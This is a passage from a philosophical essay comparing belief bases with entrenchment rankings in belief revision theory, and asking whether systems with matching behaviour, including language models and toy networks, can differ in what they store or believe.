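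The ranking and the base give Cora the same beliefs after she learns ¬p, but different beliefs if she merely gives up p. Her base contains only p∧q, so contracting it leaves nothing. Her ranking adds two worlds to the original one, and p→q is true in all three, so she keeps p→q. This is the disagreement over recovery again, because if Cora has kept p→q, adding p back also restores q.

Severe withdrawal, which also violates recovery, gives a third result. Under its simpler rule, q survives contraction by p exactly when p < q. In terms of worlds, the believer admits every world at least as close as the closest one where p is false. The next table shows what each person still believes after giving up p.

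| Believer | Contracting the base | Entrenchment rule | Severe withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | q | q | p∨q |
| Bob | p↔q | p↔q | q→p |
| Cora | nothing | p→q | nothing |

If Abe, Bob and Cora give up p in order to accept ¬p, the three methods agree on what each of them ends up believing. Abe believes q, because p∨q and ¬p together imply q. Bob believes ¬q, and Cora has no view about q.

Makinson (1987), in *On the status of the postulate of recovery*, showed how contractions that keep different beliefs can still lead to the same revisions. The contractions that satisfy the basic AGM postulates, except possibly recovery, fall into classes whose members all produce the same revisions, and each class contains exactly one contraction that satisfies recovery. Rott and Pagnucco add that no class contains more than one severe withdrawal. In each class, the contraction that satisfies recovery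 keeps the most. The one that keeps the least retains only consequences of the belief being given up, which Rott and Pagnucco consider counterintuitive.

So a single contradiction cannot show whether someone's contractions satisfy recovery. Even a complete record of how a person would respond to every possible contradiction would not be enough. The Harper identity, named after William Harper, recovers a contraction from a revision:

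K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

The Harper identity keeps the beliefs that the person holds both before and after accepting ¬p. But it always produces the contraction in the class that satisfies recovery, even if the person uses a different one. Fermé devised a similar identity for one kind of contraction without recovery, but it also needs a function that selects which conditional to remove, which the person's revisions do not determine.

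Withdrawing p and then reinstating it can reveal the difference. Suppose Cora hears that the report about the party was unreliable, gives up p without accepting ¬p, and then learns that p is true after all. If she follows the entrenchment rule, she believes q again. If she contracts her base, she believes only p. The same procedure separates the entrenchment rule from severe withdrawal in Abe's case, because severe withdrawal leaves him with p∨q, and adding p to that does not bring back q. (A bare retraction, the first half of this procedure, is also something researchers have tried on language models.)

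The result of such a test can depend on where the information comes from. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer argue in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* that recovery should hold when one source casts doubt on a belief and then withdraws the doubt, because the reason for giving up the other beliefs has gone. If a different source reinstates the belief, the original doubt about the other beliefs remains. Cora might reasonably regain q in the first case but not in the second, so her failure to regain it would be informative only if the same source had raised and withdrawn the doubt.

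### What a ranking cannot copy

If bases and policies were two notations for the same thing, every change made with a base could also be described as a policy on the belief set. Logicians have an exact description of the contractions to be copied. A contraction ÷ on a consistent belief set K is base-generated if K has a base A with its own contraction −, and K ÷ p = Cn(A − p) for every p. Hansson proved that partial meet contraction on a finite base generates ÷ exactly when ÷ satisfies eight postulates. Five of them are the basic AGM postulates other than recovery:

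- The result is logically closed (closure).
- It does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth (success).
- It contains nothing new (inclusion).
- If the person did not believe p, nothing changes (vacuity).
- Giving up logically equivalent sentences has the same result (extensionality).

The other three reflect the structure of the base:

- **Finitude.** There is a finite set of sentences such that every possible result is the closure of some part of it.
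- **Symmetry.** If every possible result implies both p and q or neither, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q.
- **Conservativity.** If giving up p costs the believer something that giving up q would not, then some possible result contains all of K ÷ p and does not imply p, but would imply p if combined with K ÷ q.

In *Coherentist Contraction*, Hansson illustrates symmetry with the beliefs that Christmas Eve falls on a Friday this year and that Christmas Day falls on a Saturday. Since the two are always kept or given up together, giving up one should have the same effect as giving up the other.

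None of the eight postulates mentions a base. Hansson also reached the same contractions by asking which parts of a belief set are coherent. For example, someone who believes that they posted a letter and that a colleague in Buenos Aires has read it cannot coherently stop believing they posted it, yet still believe the colleague read it, without learning something new. Requiring every contraction to end in a coherent part of the belief set, along with a few other conditions, is equivalent to contracting some finite base.

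Fermé notes that a contraction needs to satisfy only the five AGM postulates on the list for the Levi identity to turn it into an AGM revision. So for any finite base with a consistent closure, some selection function on the belief set gives the same response as the base to every piece of news. The policy view can therefore always match the base for a single revision.

But the selection function may have to be erratic. Suppose Abe trusts p and q equally, then learns that they are not both true. Contracting {p, q} by p∧q leaves nothing, so he now believes only that at least one of them is false, and allows that both may be false. His ranking, however, places (p, ¬q) and (¬p, q) ahead of (¬p, ¬q), so under it he would still believe that one of them is true.

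Changing the ranking would not help, because no single ranking can match Abe's base in every case. The ranking must place (¬p, q) ahead of (¬p, ¬q) to match the base when he learns ¬p, but must place those two worlds level to match it when he learns that p and q are not both true. The base violates conjunctive overlap, since p∨q survives when Abe gives up p and when he gives up q, but not when he gives up p∧q.

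The ranking in Abe's column actually describes Dan, whose base is {p, q, p∨q}. Under full meet contraction, it gives the same results as Dan's base for every piece of news that can be stated using p and q. Rankings draw fewer distinctions than bases do, but this doesn't clearly count against them. If one of two equally good reports is wrong, it seems sensible to go on believing that the other is right, and Abe, with his base, has to give that belief up. A defender of bases could answer that anyone who would keep it has Dan's base.

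### Deriving a ranking from a base

In *Just Because*, Rott examines how closely a ranking derived from a base can reproduce the base's own contractions. One method, which he calls "positive", makes a belief as entrenched as the best argument for it, and an argument as good as its weakest premise. This method fails for a base whose members all have equal priority, because every belief except the logical truths then gets the same rank. In Abe's case p < p∨q would be false, so he would lose q along with p.

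Rott's "negative" method compares what the believer could keep after giving up each belief. Giving up p lets Abe keep q, while giving up p∨q leaves him with nothing, so p∨q is more entrenched. Giving up q lets him keep p, and neither {p} nor {q} contains the other, so this method does not rank p against q. Because of such gaps, numbers cannot always represent a negative ranking.

Even the better method imitates the bases imperfectly. When Abe, Bob and Cora give up p, the entrenchment rule matches Abe's and Bob's bases but keeps too many of Cora's beliefs. Severe withdrawal matches Cora's base but removes too many beliefs from the other two. Rott treats the two rules as upper and lower bounds on what the base would keep, and gives an argument that appears to show that no better approximation in terms of entrenchment is possible.

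These results should be read alongside the proof in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* that the two theories are equivalent. The paper describes the foundations theory as giving beliefs a structure beyond their logical relations. It also concludes from the proof that two systems for default reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that later information may overturn, can represent the same patterns of inference. David Poole's system uses as many default assumptions as the facts allow, much as a believer keeps as much of a base as possible. Yoav Shoham's uses only the most preferred situations that fit the facts, as in Grove's system of spheres.

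An equivalence of this kind concerns what two theories can represent, so it gives no reason to say that Abe stores two sentences rather than a policy, or the reverse. The theories differ in how they explain the difference between Abe and Bob. Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* sets out one common version of the AGM postulates, which requires a revision rule to give the same result for any two logically equivalent bases. No single rule of that kind can treat Abe and Bob differently. The policy view therefore gives them different rules for revising the same set of beliefs, while the base view can use one rule for both and explain the difference by what each of them stores.

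### Repeated changes

The policy view faces a harder problem when a second piece of news arrives. After Abe has accepted ¬p, his base is {¬p, q}, and he can contract or revise it as before. On the policy view, he has a new belief set, Cn({¬p, q}), but his selection function was defined for the old one. The AGM postulates do not specify a selection function for the new set. Freund and Lehmann (2002) observe in *Belief revision and rational inference* that the postulates seem to govern revisions of one belief set, and not to constrain how two different belief sets respond to the same sentence.

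Suppose Abe learns that the party will oppose the subsidy, and then that this report was false and the party will support it. He ought to return to his original beliefs. But the AGM postulates allow his new policy to rank (p, ¬q) ahead of (p, q), in which case he would conclude that Ms Smith will vote against the proposal, although nobody has said anything about her.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates in 1997 to connect one revision with the next. They concern someone who learns p and then q:

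- If q implies p, the result is the same as learning q alone.
- If q contradicts p, the result is again the same as learning q alone.
- If learning q alone would lead to believing p, so does learning p and then q.
- If learning q alone would not lead to believing ¬p, neither does learning p and then q.

The second postulate returns Abe to his original beliefs, but it cannot hold for every belief set if a revision depends only on the belief set and the news. Suppose Eve believes only that the party or Ms Smith will back the subsidy (p∨q), and Frank has no opinions at all. Both learn p. Since p implies p∨q, they now have the same belief set, Cn({p}). Then both learn ¬p. Under the postulate, each should end up as if they had heard only the second piece of news, so Eve should believe q and Frank should have no opinion about q. But a rule that uses only the belief set and the news must give them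 both the same beliefs.

Chopra and colleagues report that the second postulate is inconsistent with the original AGM postulates for this kind of reason, and that the inconsistency disappears if revision applies to epistemic states. An epistemic state includes a ranking of worlds, and the person believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds. Eve and Frank can then have the same beliefs but different epistemic states. Their belief bases also differ, since Eve's is {p∨q, p} and Frank's is {p}.

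Even the four postulates together do not determine the next ranking. They require that learning ¬p preserve the order among the worlds where p is true and the order among the worlds where p is false, but they do not specify how far the worlds where p is false move relative to the others. One rule, natural revision, moves only the closest worlds where p is false to the front, while another moves every world where p is false ahead of every world where p is true.

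Given the ranking in Abe's column, the two rules agree about what he believes after learning ¬p, but they disagree if he then learns ¬q. Under the second rule he believes that both the party and Ms Smith oppose the subsidy, which is also what his base implies. Under natural revision the closest remaining world is (p, ¬q), so he goes back to believing that the party supports it, although the new information concerned only Ms Smith. Natural revision still has a claim to be taken seriously. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) shows that combining two proposed principles linking repeated revision to repeated contraction would make it the only rational kind of revision.

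Belief bases also have problems here. In *Two Representations for Iterative Non-prioritized Change*, Bochman argues that the base and AGM approaches both lose information, and that the loss becomes apparent only when beliefs change again. In an example adapted from Hansson, one friend tells a student that Niamey is in Nigeria (a), and an equally reliable friend tells her that it has a university (b). She then has to give up the belief that both are true. Contracting her base to remove that belief leaves the base empty. The AGM model leaves a∨b, the belief that at least one of the two is true, which Bochman considers the right result.

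Suppose the student next has to rule out a. She should then believe b again, because she dropped it only when she could not choose between the two. Neither approach gives this result. Her base is already empty, and in the AGM model she no longer believes a, so giving it up changes nothing. Bochman solves this by keeping {a} and {b} as separate alternatives and having her believe whatever both support. Ruling out a then leaves only {b}, so she believes b again.

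Defenders of the policy view also need to explain where rankings come from. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, complains that postulates specify what revisions must do but not what they can do, such as whether they can ever reach a particular state of belief. A base suggests a history, such as that Abe heard Ms Smith announce her vote, or that Bob knows she votes with her party. A ranking can record the effects of such a history, but only if each new piece of information changes the ranking in the right way.

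The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes operations that move a sentence up or down the ranking without altering the belief set. Some information would have only this effect. If Bob hears that Ms Smith once defied her party, he may keep all his earlier beliefs but respond differently when the party changes its mind. What he has learned must be stored somewhere. Once a ranking is part of the stored state, a defender of the policy view can no longer say that Abe and Bob store the same things, only that the difference between them is not a difference in belief.

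### Whether conditionals are beliefs

That claim depends on whether the belief set includes conditionals such as "if the party opposes the subsidy, Ms Smith will still vote for it". Abe would agree with this one and Bob would not. Under the Ramsey test, which is based on a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a person believes "if p, then q" exactly when they would believe q after revising their beliefs by p. If such conditionals belong in the belief set, Abe and Bob have different beliefs before any news arrives, and anyone could find this out by asking them.

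Gärdenfors has an answer to this, but it faces two problems. He proved that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a set of plausible postulates for revision. The test also conflicts with contraction, because giving up a belief can lead someone to accept a new conditional, so contraction would sometimes add beliefs. One response is to reject the test. Levi instead accepts it as a standard for when a conditional is acceptable, but denies that acceptable conditionals belong to the belief set. On his account, Abe and Bob can still have all the same beliefs. When they answer the question about Ms Smith differently, they are reporting how they would change their minds.

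## The view that matching behaviour leaves nothing further to differ

Dispositionalists hold that believing something consists in being disposed to act and react in certain ways, and that how people would change their minds is therefore part of what they believe. On this view, Abe and Bob differ before any news arrives, and it doesn't matter whether we attribute the difference to a stored sentence or to a policy. The view also implies that two people who would respond alike in every possible circumstance have the same beliefs, whatever is going on inside them.

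### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) introduces the idea with an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. If a scan later showed nothing resembling a brain, his friends would be astonished, but they might well still say that he knew the rules of football.

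Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is a classic source for this approach, thought mental properties resemble brittleness. Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that Ryle took brittleness to be the mere fact that a thing breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking.

Early versions of dispositionalism tried to define each belief by outward behaviour, and faced two objections. First, no belief produces a particular behaviour by itself. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think umbrellas work. Second, a belief may never affect outward behaviour, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet to stay safe.

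Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, widens the range of dispositions to deal with such cases. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he is disposed to say so and to offer a guest a beer, but also to feel surprise if he finds none and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a stereotype, and to believe something is to match its stereotype well enough. No single disposition is essential, and a person who has only some of them may be somewhere between believing and not believing. Some failures to match the stereotype don't count against belief, for example if Joe stays silent because speaking would set off a bomb. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that the theory still fails with these changes.

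Abe and Bob both match the stereotype for believing that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy. They would say so, plan on it and feel surprised if she didn't. Only Abe matches the stereotype for believing that she would vote for it even if the party opposed it. A dispositionalist can therefore treat that conditional either as one more belief or as a fact about how Abe would change his mind, without saying anything different about Abe himself.

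Interpretationism, a close relative of dispositionalism, concentrates on behaviour that an outsider could observe and interpret. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what someone will do. We can use physics to predict a diver's path through the air, and knowledge of what hearts are for to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. But when Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food, the easiest way to see the pattern is to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett holds that having a belief consists only in showing such a pattern. He and Donald Davidson accept that two interpretations may fit a person equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

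Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter uses only behaviour, while David Lewis's starts from all the physical facts. Only Davidson's version guarantees that two systems with the same behaviour get the same interpretation.

### Quine's two grammars

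Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raises the same issue about rules of grammar. He imagines two Danish schools that teach boys English from different systems of rules. The systems are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both systems fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it and can state its rules. Native speakers never learned either system, so both fit their speech without guiding it.

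Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular system. Quine doubted that this claim meant anything until someone said what evidence could favour one of two equivalent systems over the other. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking native speakers which is right won't help, because linguists don't yet know what the question means. Since the two grammars agree about which sentences are well formed, any real difference has to show in something else speakers are disposed to do. Quine suggests looking at which transformations or inferences they will accept.

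A belief base is like a grammar in that a finite list generates an infinite set, and Quine himself mentions alternative axiom systems in mathematics as a parallel. Abe's and Bob's bases meet his demand, because the two men draw different conclusions when the party changes its mind. The bases {p, q} and {p, ¬¬q} do not. Swapping a sentence for a logical equivalent never affects a revision, so by Quine's standard there is no sense in asking which of the two Abe really has. (Gareth Evans later answered Quine by appealing to the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities.)

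### Interpreting language models

Interpretationism lets researchers discuss a language model's beliefs without first locating them in its weights. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's criterion that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do. On this account, an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but it isn't necessary. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program built around a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little would connect the agent's many conversations over the day or explain how the party took shape.

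Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the criterion into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, of which three were about how likely something was and 13 called for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. They estimated the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They allowed only simple links between the number and the answers. For instance, a higher degree of belief had to make the corresponding action more likely.

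For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often had a higher confidence threshold when a choice was worded as a bet than when it was worded differently.

In these results, even imaginary bets were informative about the strongest models' beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, had expected behaviour to reveal little about a model's beliefs, because a model only produces text and nobody can pay it for winning a bet. They recommended looking inside the network instead, though they granted that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations.

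Still, the experiment measured only what a model believed about each case at the time. Abe and Bob would both score highly on the party's support and on Ms Smith's vote, and none of the 16 questions introduced a new fact to test what else would change. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's estimate depended on the reasoning it had written out. In a separate test of two models, which piece of reasoning came first accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a single case. What counts as matching behaviour therefore depends on whether one takes the believer to be the model or the model together with its text.

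### Three kinds of match

People who say that two systems behave alike may mean any of three things:

- **Matching on a test.** The systems give the same answers to every question on some list.
- **Matching on every input.** Two frozen models give the same output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever type.
- **Matching after all training.** Two models give the same outputs now, and would still do so after any course of further training, provided both received the same one.

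Abe and Bob agree on every question about the vote, but only while nobody gives them news. If they were frozen language models, a user could type that the party has decided to oppose the subsidy and then ask how Ms Smith will vote. Their answers would differ, so the models would not match on every input, even though their weights had not changed.

Two models that match on every input can still behave differently after the same further training. For example, suppose a toy network accepts only two inputs, a question about the party and a question about Ms Smith. A positive output means yes and a negative one means no. The network has three weights, u, v and w, and its output is u for the party and v + wu for Ms Smith.

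| Network | Weights (u, v, w) | Party | Ms Smith | Party after training | Ms Smith after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Abe | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Like Bob | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Before training, the two networks agree on every input. Training them on the party question until the answer is −1 changes only u, because v and w don't affect that answer. The network like Abe still predicts that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, but the other now predicts that she won't. Large networks are much less neatly organised, so only experiments can show whether two of them trained to match will respond differently to further training.

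A dispositionalist has to say whether training is something a network responds to, as a person responds to news, or an operation that turns it into a different system, as brain surgery might. The two toy networks had the same beliefs before training if it is like surgery, but already differed if it is like news. Language models acquire most of their information through training, which is a good reason to compare it with news. The comparison also fits Chalmers's view, which places a network's standing beliefs in its weights and its momentary judgements in its activity.

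### Indistinguishable states

The American mathematician Edward Moore defined matching behaviour precisely in 1956. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state has an output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. Two states, in the same machine or in different ones, are indistinguishable when every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both.

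Suppose the only news Abe and Bob ever receive is that the party supports the subsidy or that the party opposes it. Each of them then needs just two states. Grace gives the same answers as Abe but has an extra state. Whenever someone repeats that the party supports the subsidy, she switches between two of her states, Grace 1 and Grace 2, though this never affects what she says.

| State | Will the party support it? | Will Ms Smith vote for it? | Next state on hearing of support | Next state on hearing of opposition |
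|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe 1 | yes | yes | Abe 1 | Abe 2 |
| Abe 2 | no | yes | Abe 1 | Abe 2 |
| Bob 1 | yes | yes | Bob 1 | Bob 2 |
| Bob 2 | no | no | Bob 1 | Bob 2 |
| Grace 1 | yes | yes | Grace 2 | Grace 3 |
| Grace 2 | yes | yes | Grace 1 | Grace 3 |
| Grace 3 | no | yes | Grace 1 | Grace 3 |

To find the indistinguishable states, we first group those that give the same answers. Abe 1, Bob 1, Grace 1 and Grace 2 form one group, Abe 2 and Grace 3 form another, and Bob 2 is alone. We then split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input. News of the party's opposition takes Bob 1 to Bob 2 but takes the other three to the group containing Abe 2, so Bob 1 needs its own group. We repeat this until no more groups split, which here takes one round. Merging the states in each group reduces Grace's three states to two and makes her machine the same as Abe's apart from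 the names.

Moore proved that the smallest machine equivalent to a given one is unique, apart from the names of its states. His proof covered machines that can get from any state to any other, but the result also holds for a machine with a fixed starting state once its unreachable states are removed. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) relates this work to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that two histories lead to the same state of the smallest machine if no later sequence of inputs could reveal which had occurred. Each state therefore records exactly the information about the past that could still affect behaviour.

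The theorem applies to neural networks if updates count as inputs. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of digits, so a network has a finite number of possible states, and each training example moves it from one to another. If two networks respond alike to every sequence of questions and training examples, they have the same smallest machine and differ only in how they implement it. For example, an engineer could swap two units in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections. The outputs would stay the same, even after ordinary training, which applies the same rule to every unit in a layer. It would be strange to say that the swap had changed the network's beliefs. A dispositionalist can likewise say that a base and a ranking of possible worlds hold the same beliefs if they respond alike to every sequence of news.

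The argument depends on what counts as an input. If directly changing the weight at a particular address counted, even networks that differ only in having some units swapped would be distinguishable, because the same address would hold different weights in each. So the dispositionalist needs a reason to count training as an input but not direct changes to weights. Model editing is an awkward case, since engineers use such changes to teach a network a fact.

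### Block's lookup table

Ned Block argues that whether a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, can depend on how it produces its behaviour, even when the behaviour is perfect. He imagines a huge team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would have a sensible answer to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

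Nobody could build the list, because by Block's rough estimate it would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a theory of what intelligence *is* has to cover every logically possible machine, including ones nobody could build. He also denies that the one-hour limit distinguishes the machine from a person, since people have limits too, and no human could keep up a conversation for 500 years.

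One reply is to accept that the machine has a mind. Block describes philosophers who would say the same of a friend whose head turned out to be full of tiny operators, because inner differences that never affect behaviour seem irrelevant to them. Schwitzgebel's account allows the reply that the machine lacks many of the dispositions that belong to believing, since it never feels surprise or draws a conclusion privately. This fits most people's reaction better, but it gives up the claim that matching outward behaviour leaves nothing further to differ, because private feelings and inferences are not outward behaviour.

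Even if Block is right, he has not shown that two genuine believers with matching behaviour can have different beliefs. Block himself says that Martians could be intelligent despite processing information very differently from humans. His argument requires only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, and searching a prepared list is an extreme one. One could agree with Block about the lookup table and still say that Abe and Grace believe the same things.

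### The limits of testing

Testing two systems on a list of questions shows only whether they match on that list. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words has about 10^470 possible inputs that are 100 pieces long. If inputs have a maximum length, their number is finite and they could all be tested in principle, but any real test will cover only a tiny fraction of them. The untested inputs can matter a great deal. For example, a programmer could easily write a program that responds as Abe would unless the input contains a particular 40-digit number, in which case it responds as Bob would.

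Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. It helps testers to know how many states the machines have, because if two machines can be distinguished at all, some sequence of inputs shorter than their combined number of states will distinguish them. Abe and Bob have four states between them, so a sequence of at most three inputs must be enough, and in fact one input is. But a network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000,000 possible states, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

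Further training makes the task harder still, since it can continue indefinitely and each course of training changes the network. Researchers can at least begin every trial with a fresh copy of the original weights. They can't do this with a person. Once Abe has heard that the party opposes the subsidy, nobody can return him to his earlier state and try different news.

Anyone who knows how a network computes its outputs can prove, as testing cannot, that swapping two of its units will never change those outputs, before or after ordinary training. But the proof relies on knowing what is inside the network, which Davidson's interpreter has to do without.

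## The view that storage is a matter of causal structure

Quine asked what evidence could favour one of two equivalent systems of rules. Gareth Evans's *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, first published in 1981, looks for that evidence in the causes of a speaker's abilities. Each system divides its content into axioms, and a speaker has one system rather than the other if the internal states that cause the speaker's answers are divided in the same way as its axioms. These states don't have to be written sentences.

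### A language with 100 sentences

Evans's example is a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, which makes 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". So *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* that Harry is happy.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) compares three theories that assign these meanings:

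- **The list** has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. For example, *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.
- **The 21-axiom theory** has ten axioms for names (*a* refers to John) and ten for predicates (a thing satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald). The last axiom is a rule for combining them: a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate.
- **The 20-axiom theory** has the same axioms for names but builds the combining rule into each predicate. For example, *F* followed by a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald.

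To give the meaning of *Fa*, the list needs one axiom, the 21-axiom theory needs three and the 20-axiom theory needs two.

The theories are only roughly like belief bases with the same closure. The 21-axiom theory implies that *a* refers to John, but the list doesn't, because its axioms mention only whole sentences. Still, all three theories agree about every sentence, and they only have to explain judgements about sentences.

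### Learning, losing and revising a word

Evans calls the relation between speakers and axioms "tacit knowledge". Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the definition. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if the speaker has the following disposition. Whenever the speaker tacitly knows that a predicate Φ applies to exactly the things with some property, and hears Φ*a*, the speaker will judge that Φ*a* is true if and only if John has that property. The definition for predicates is the same, with the roles of name and predicate exchanged.

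Someone who had memorised all 100 sentences separately would also make these judgements. Evans therefore requires a "full-blooded" disposition, which means that a single state must help to cause the judgements about all ten sentences containing *a*. A speaker who memorised the sentences separately has 100 states, each helping to cause the judgements about one sentence. A speaker who builds up meanings from words has 20 states, each helping to cause the judgements about ten sentences, with two states contributing for each sentence.

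Suppose a speaker learns that *Fk*, which contains a new name, means that Mary is bald. With the list, the speaker has gained one sentence and must learn *Gk*, *Hk* and the other seven separately. With either of the other theories, the speaker can add an axiom for *k* and understand all ten sentences. If one state is destroyed, a speaker with the list loses a single sentence, while a speaker with either of the other theories loses every sentence that contains a particular word.

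The table shows how many sentences a change to one axiom affects.

| Change to one axiom | List | 21 axioms | 20 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an axiom for a new name | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Losing the axiom for a word | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Revising what a name refers to | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Revising how words combine | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Evans's evidence against the list would be that speakers understand new combinations of familiar words, and that when they lose one sentence they tend to lose others that share a word with it. But this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two theories with axioms for words. If a speaker lost all 100 sentences, the cause could be the loss of the combining rule in the 21-axiom theory or damage to all the words in the 20-axiom theory.

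### Davies's mirror requirement

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a requirement that the causal structure of a speaker's states mirror the derivational structure of the theory. *Interpreting Images*, which applies the idea to pictures, states the condition for any sentences s₁ to sₙ and a further sentence s. Whenever the axioms that give the meanings of s₁ to sₙ also give the meaning of s, the states that explain the speaker's judgements about s₁ to sₙ must be enough to explain a judgement about s.

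For example, the axioms for *Fa* and *Gb* also give the meanings of *Fb* and *Ga*, so the states behind the first two sentences must be enough for the other two. Ten sentences that pair each name with a different predicate use every axiom, so the states behind them must be enough for the remaining 90. Conversely, if the states behind some sentences are enough for another sentence, the axioms for those sentences must also give its meaning. Otherwise everyone who understood the language would count as having the list, since each axiom on it gives the meaning of only one sentence.

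This condition doesn't distinguish the 21-axiom theory from the 20-axiom theory. Every derivation in the 21-axiom theory uses the combining rule, so any sentences that supply the axioms for a name and a predicate also supply the rule. Davies therefore needs evidence from revision. Suppose a speaker discovers that *Fa* is about the past and means that John was bald. If the speaker has the 21-axiom theory and changes the combining rule, the meanings of all 100 sentences change. A speaker with the 20-axiom theory can change the axiom for *F*, but this affects only ten sentences, and the axioms for the other nine predicates have to be changed separately.

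A correction that immediately spreads to every sentence is therefore evidence for a shared rule. Spreading only to sentences containing *F* is less informative, because a speaker with 21 axioms can choose what to revise, as Bob can when he hears about Ms Smith, and might have taken the correction as information about *F*.

Revision also helps with a counterexample that Davies devised, in which a person's brain stores the list in 100 compartments. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients flow along the rows and columns. Blocking a row destroys the person's understanding of every sentence that contains that row's name. The person seems to have only the list, yet the grid even meets the condition about sufficient states, because if the flow that supports *Fa* and *Gb* is open, so is the flow that supports *Fb*.

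Davies responds by requiring that the speaker's states also explain why revising one judgement leads to corresponding revisions in others. The grid fails this test because changing one compartment leaves the rest unchanged. By contrast, as *Interpreting Images* points out, someone who corrects a mistake about which chess symbol represents the king will read every diagram differently.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough, since there might be a similar counterexample involving revision, and Davies has not explained what it takes for a causal process to carry information. For example, a grid might happen to copy corrections along its rows, though if it always copied the right part of each one, it would be hard to say how it differed from a system with an axiom for each name.

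The requirement also applies to the two toy networks described earlier, whose outputs were u for the party and v + wu for Ms Smith. Setting u to 0 removes both networks' answers about the party. The network like Abe still gives 1 for Ms Smith, but the one like Bob now gives 0, which is neither yes nor no. On the causal view, the networks stored different beliefs even when they agreed on every input. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether training resembles news or brain surgery.

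Causal structure also offers an answer to the objection that Abe's {p, q} and Cora's {p∧q} differ only in notation. Cora has one belief if a single state causes her answers about both the party and Ms Smith, so that she cannot lose one answer without losing the other. Abe has two beliefs if he can lose the state that causes one answer, whichever it is, and still give the other.

### Wright's objections

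Wright agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be important, but questions whether it supports axioms about what words refer to. Someone could keep the list and add a causal hypothesis, for example that a single brain state contributes to understanding every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the pattern without mentioning reference. The policy view's account of Abe and Bob is similar.

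In his reply, Alexander Miller argues that a theory is a theory of meaning if it has to yield the right meanings to be satisfactory. That may be so, but Wright's expanded list yields the right meanings too. Revision gives a better reason to prefer axioms for words. If a speaker learns that *a* refers to Jack and not John, the axiom predicts that all ten sentences containing *a* will now be about Jack. The hypothesis that the sentences share a brain state predicts only that they may change together. To predict how they will change, it would have to specify what the state contributes to each sentence, as the axiom does.

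Wright also notices that Evans describes only 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. A speaker with Evans's dispositions for *a* and *F* already knows how to interpret them together, so no separate state corresponds to the combining rule. Yet the 21-axiom theory could not derive the meaning of any sentence without that rule, so Evans's definition seems to fit the 20-axiom theory better. The rule can explain Davies's evidence from revision, since only a shared rule would let one correction change all 100 sentences.

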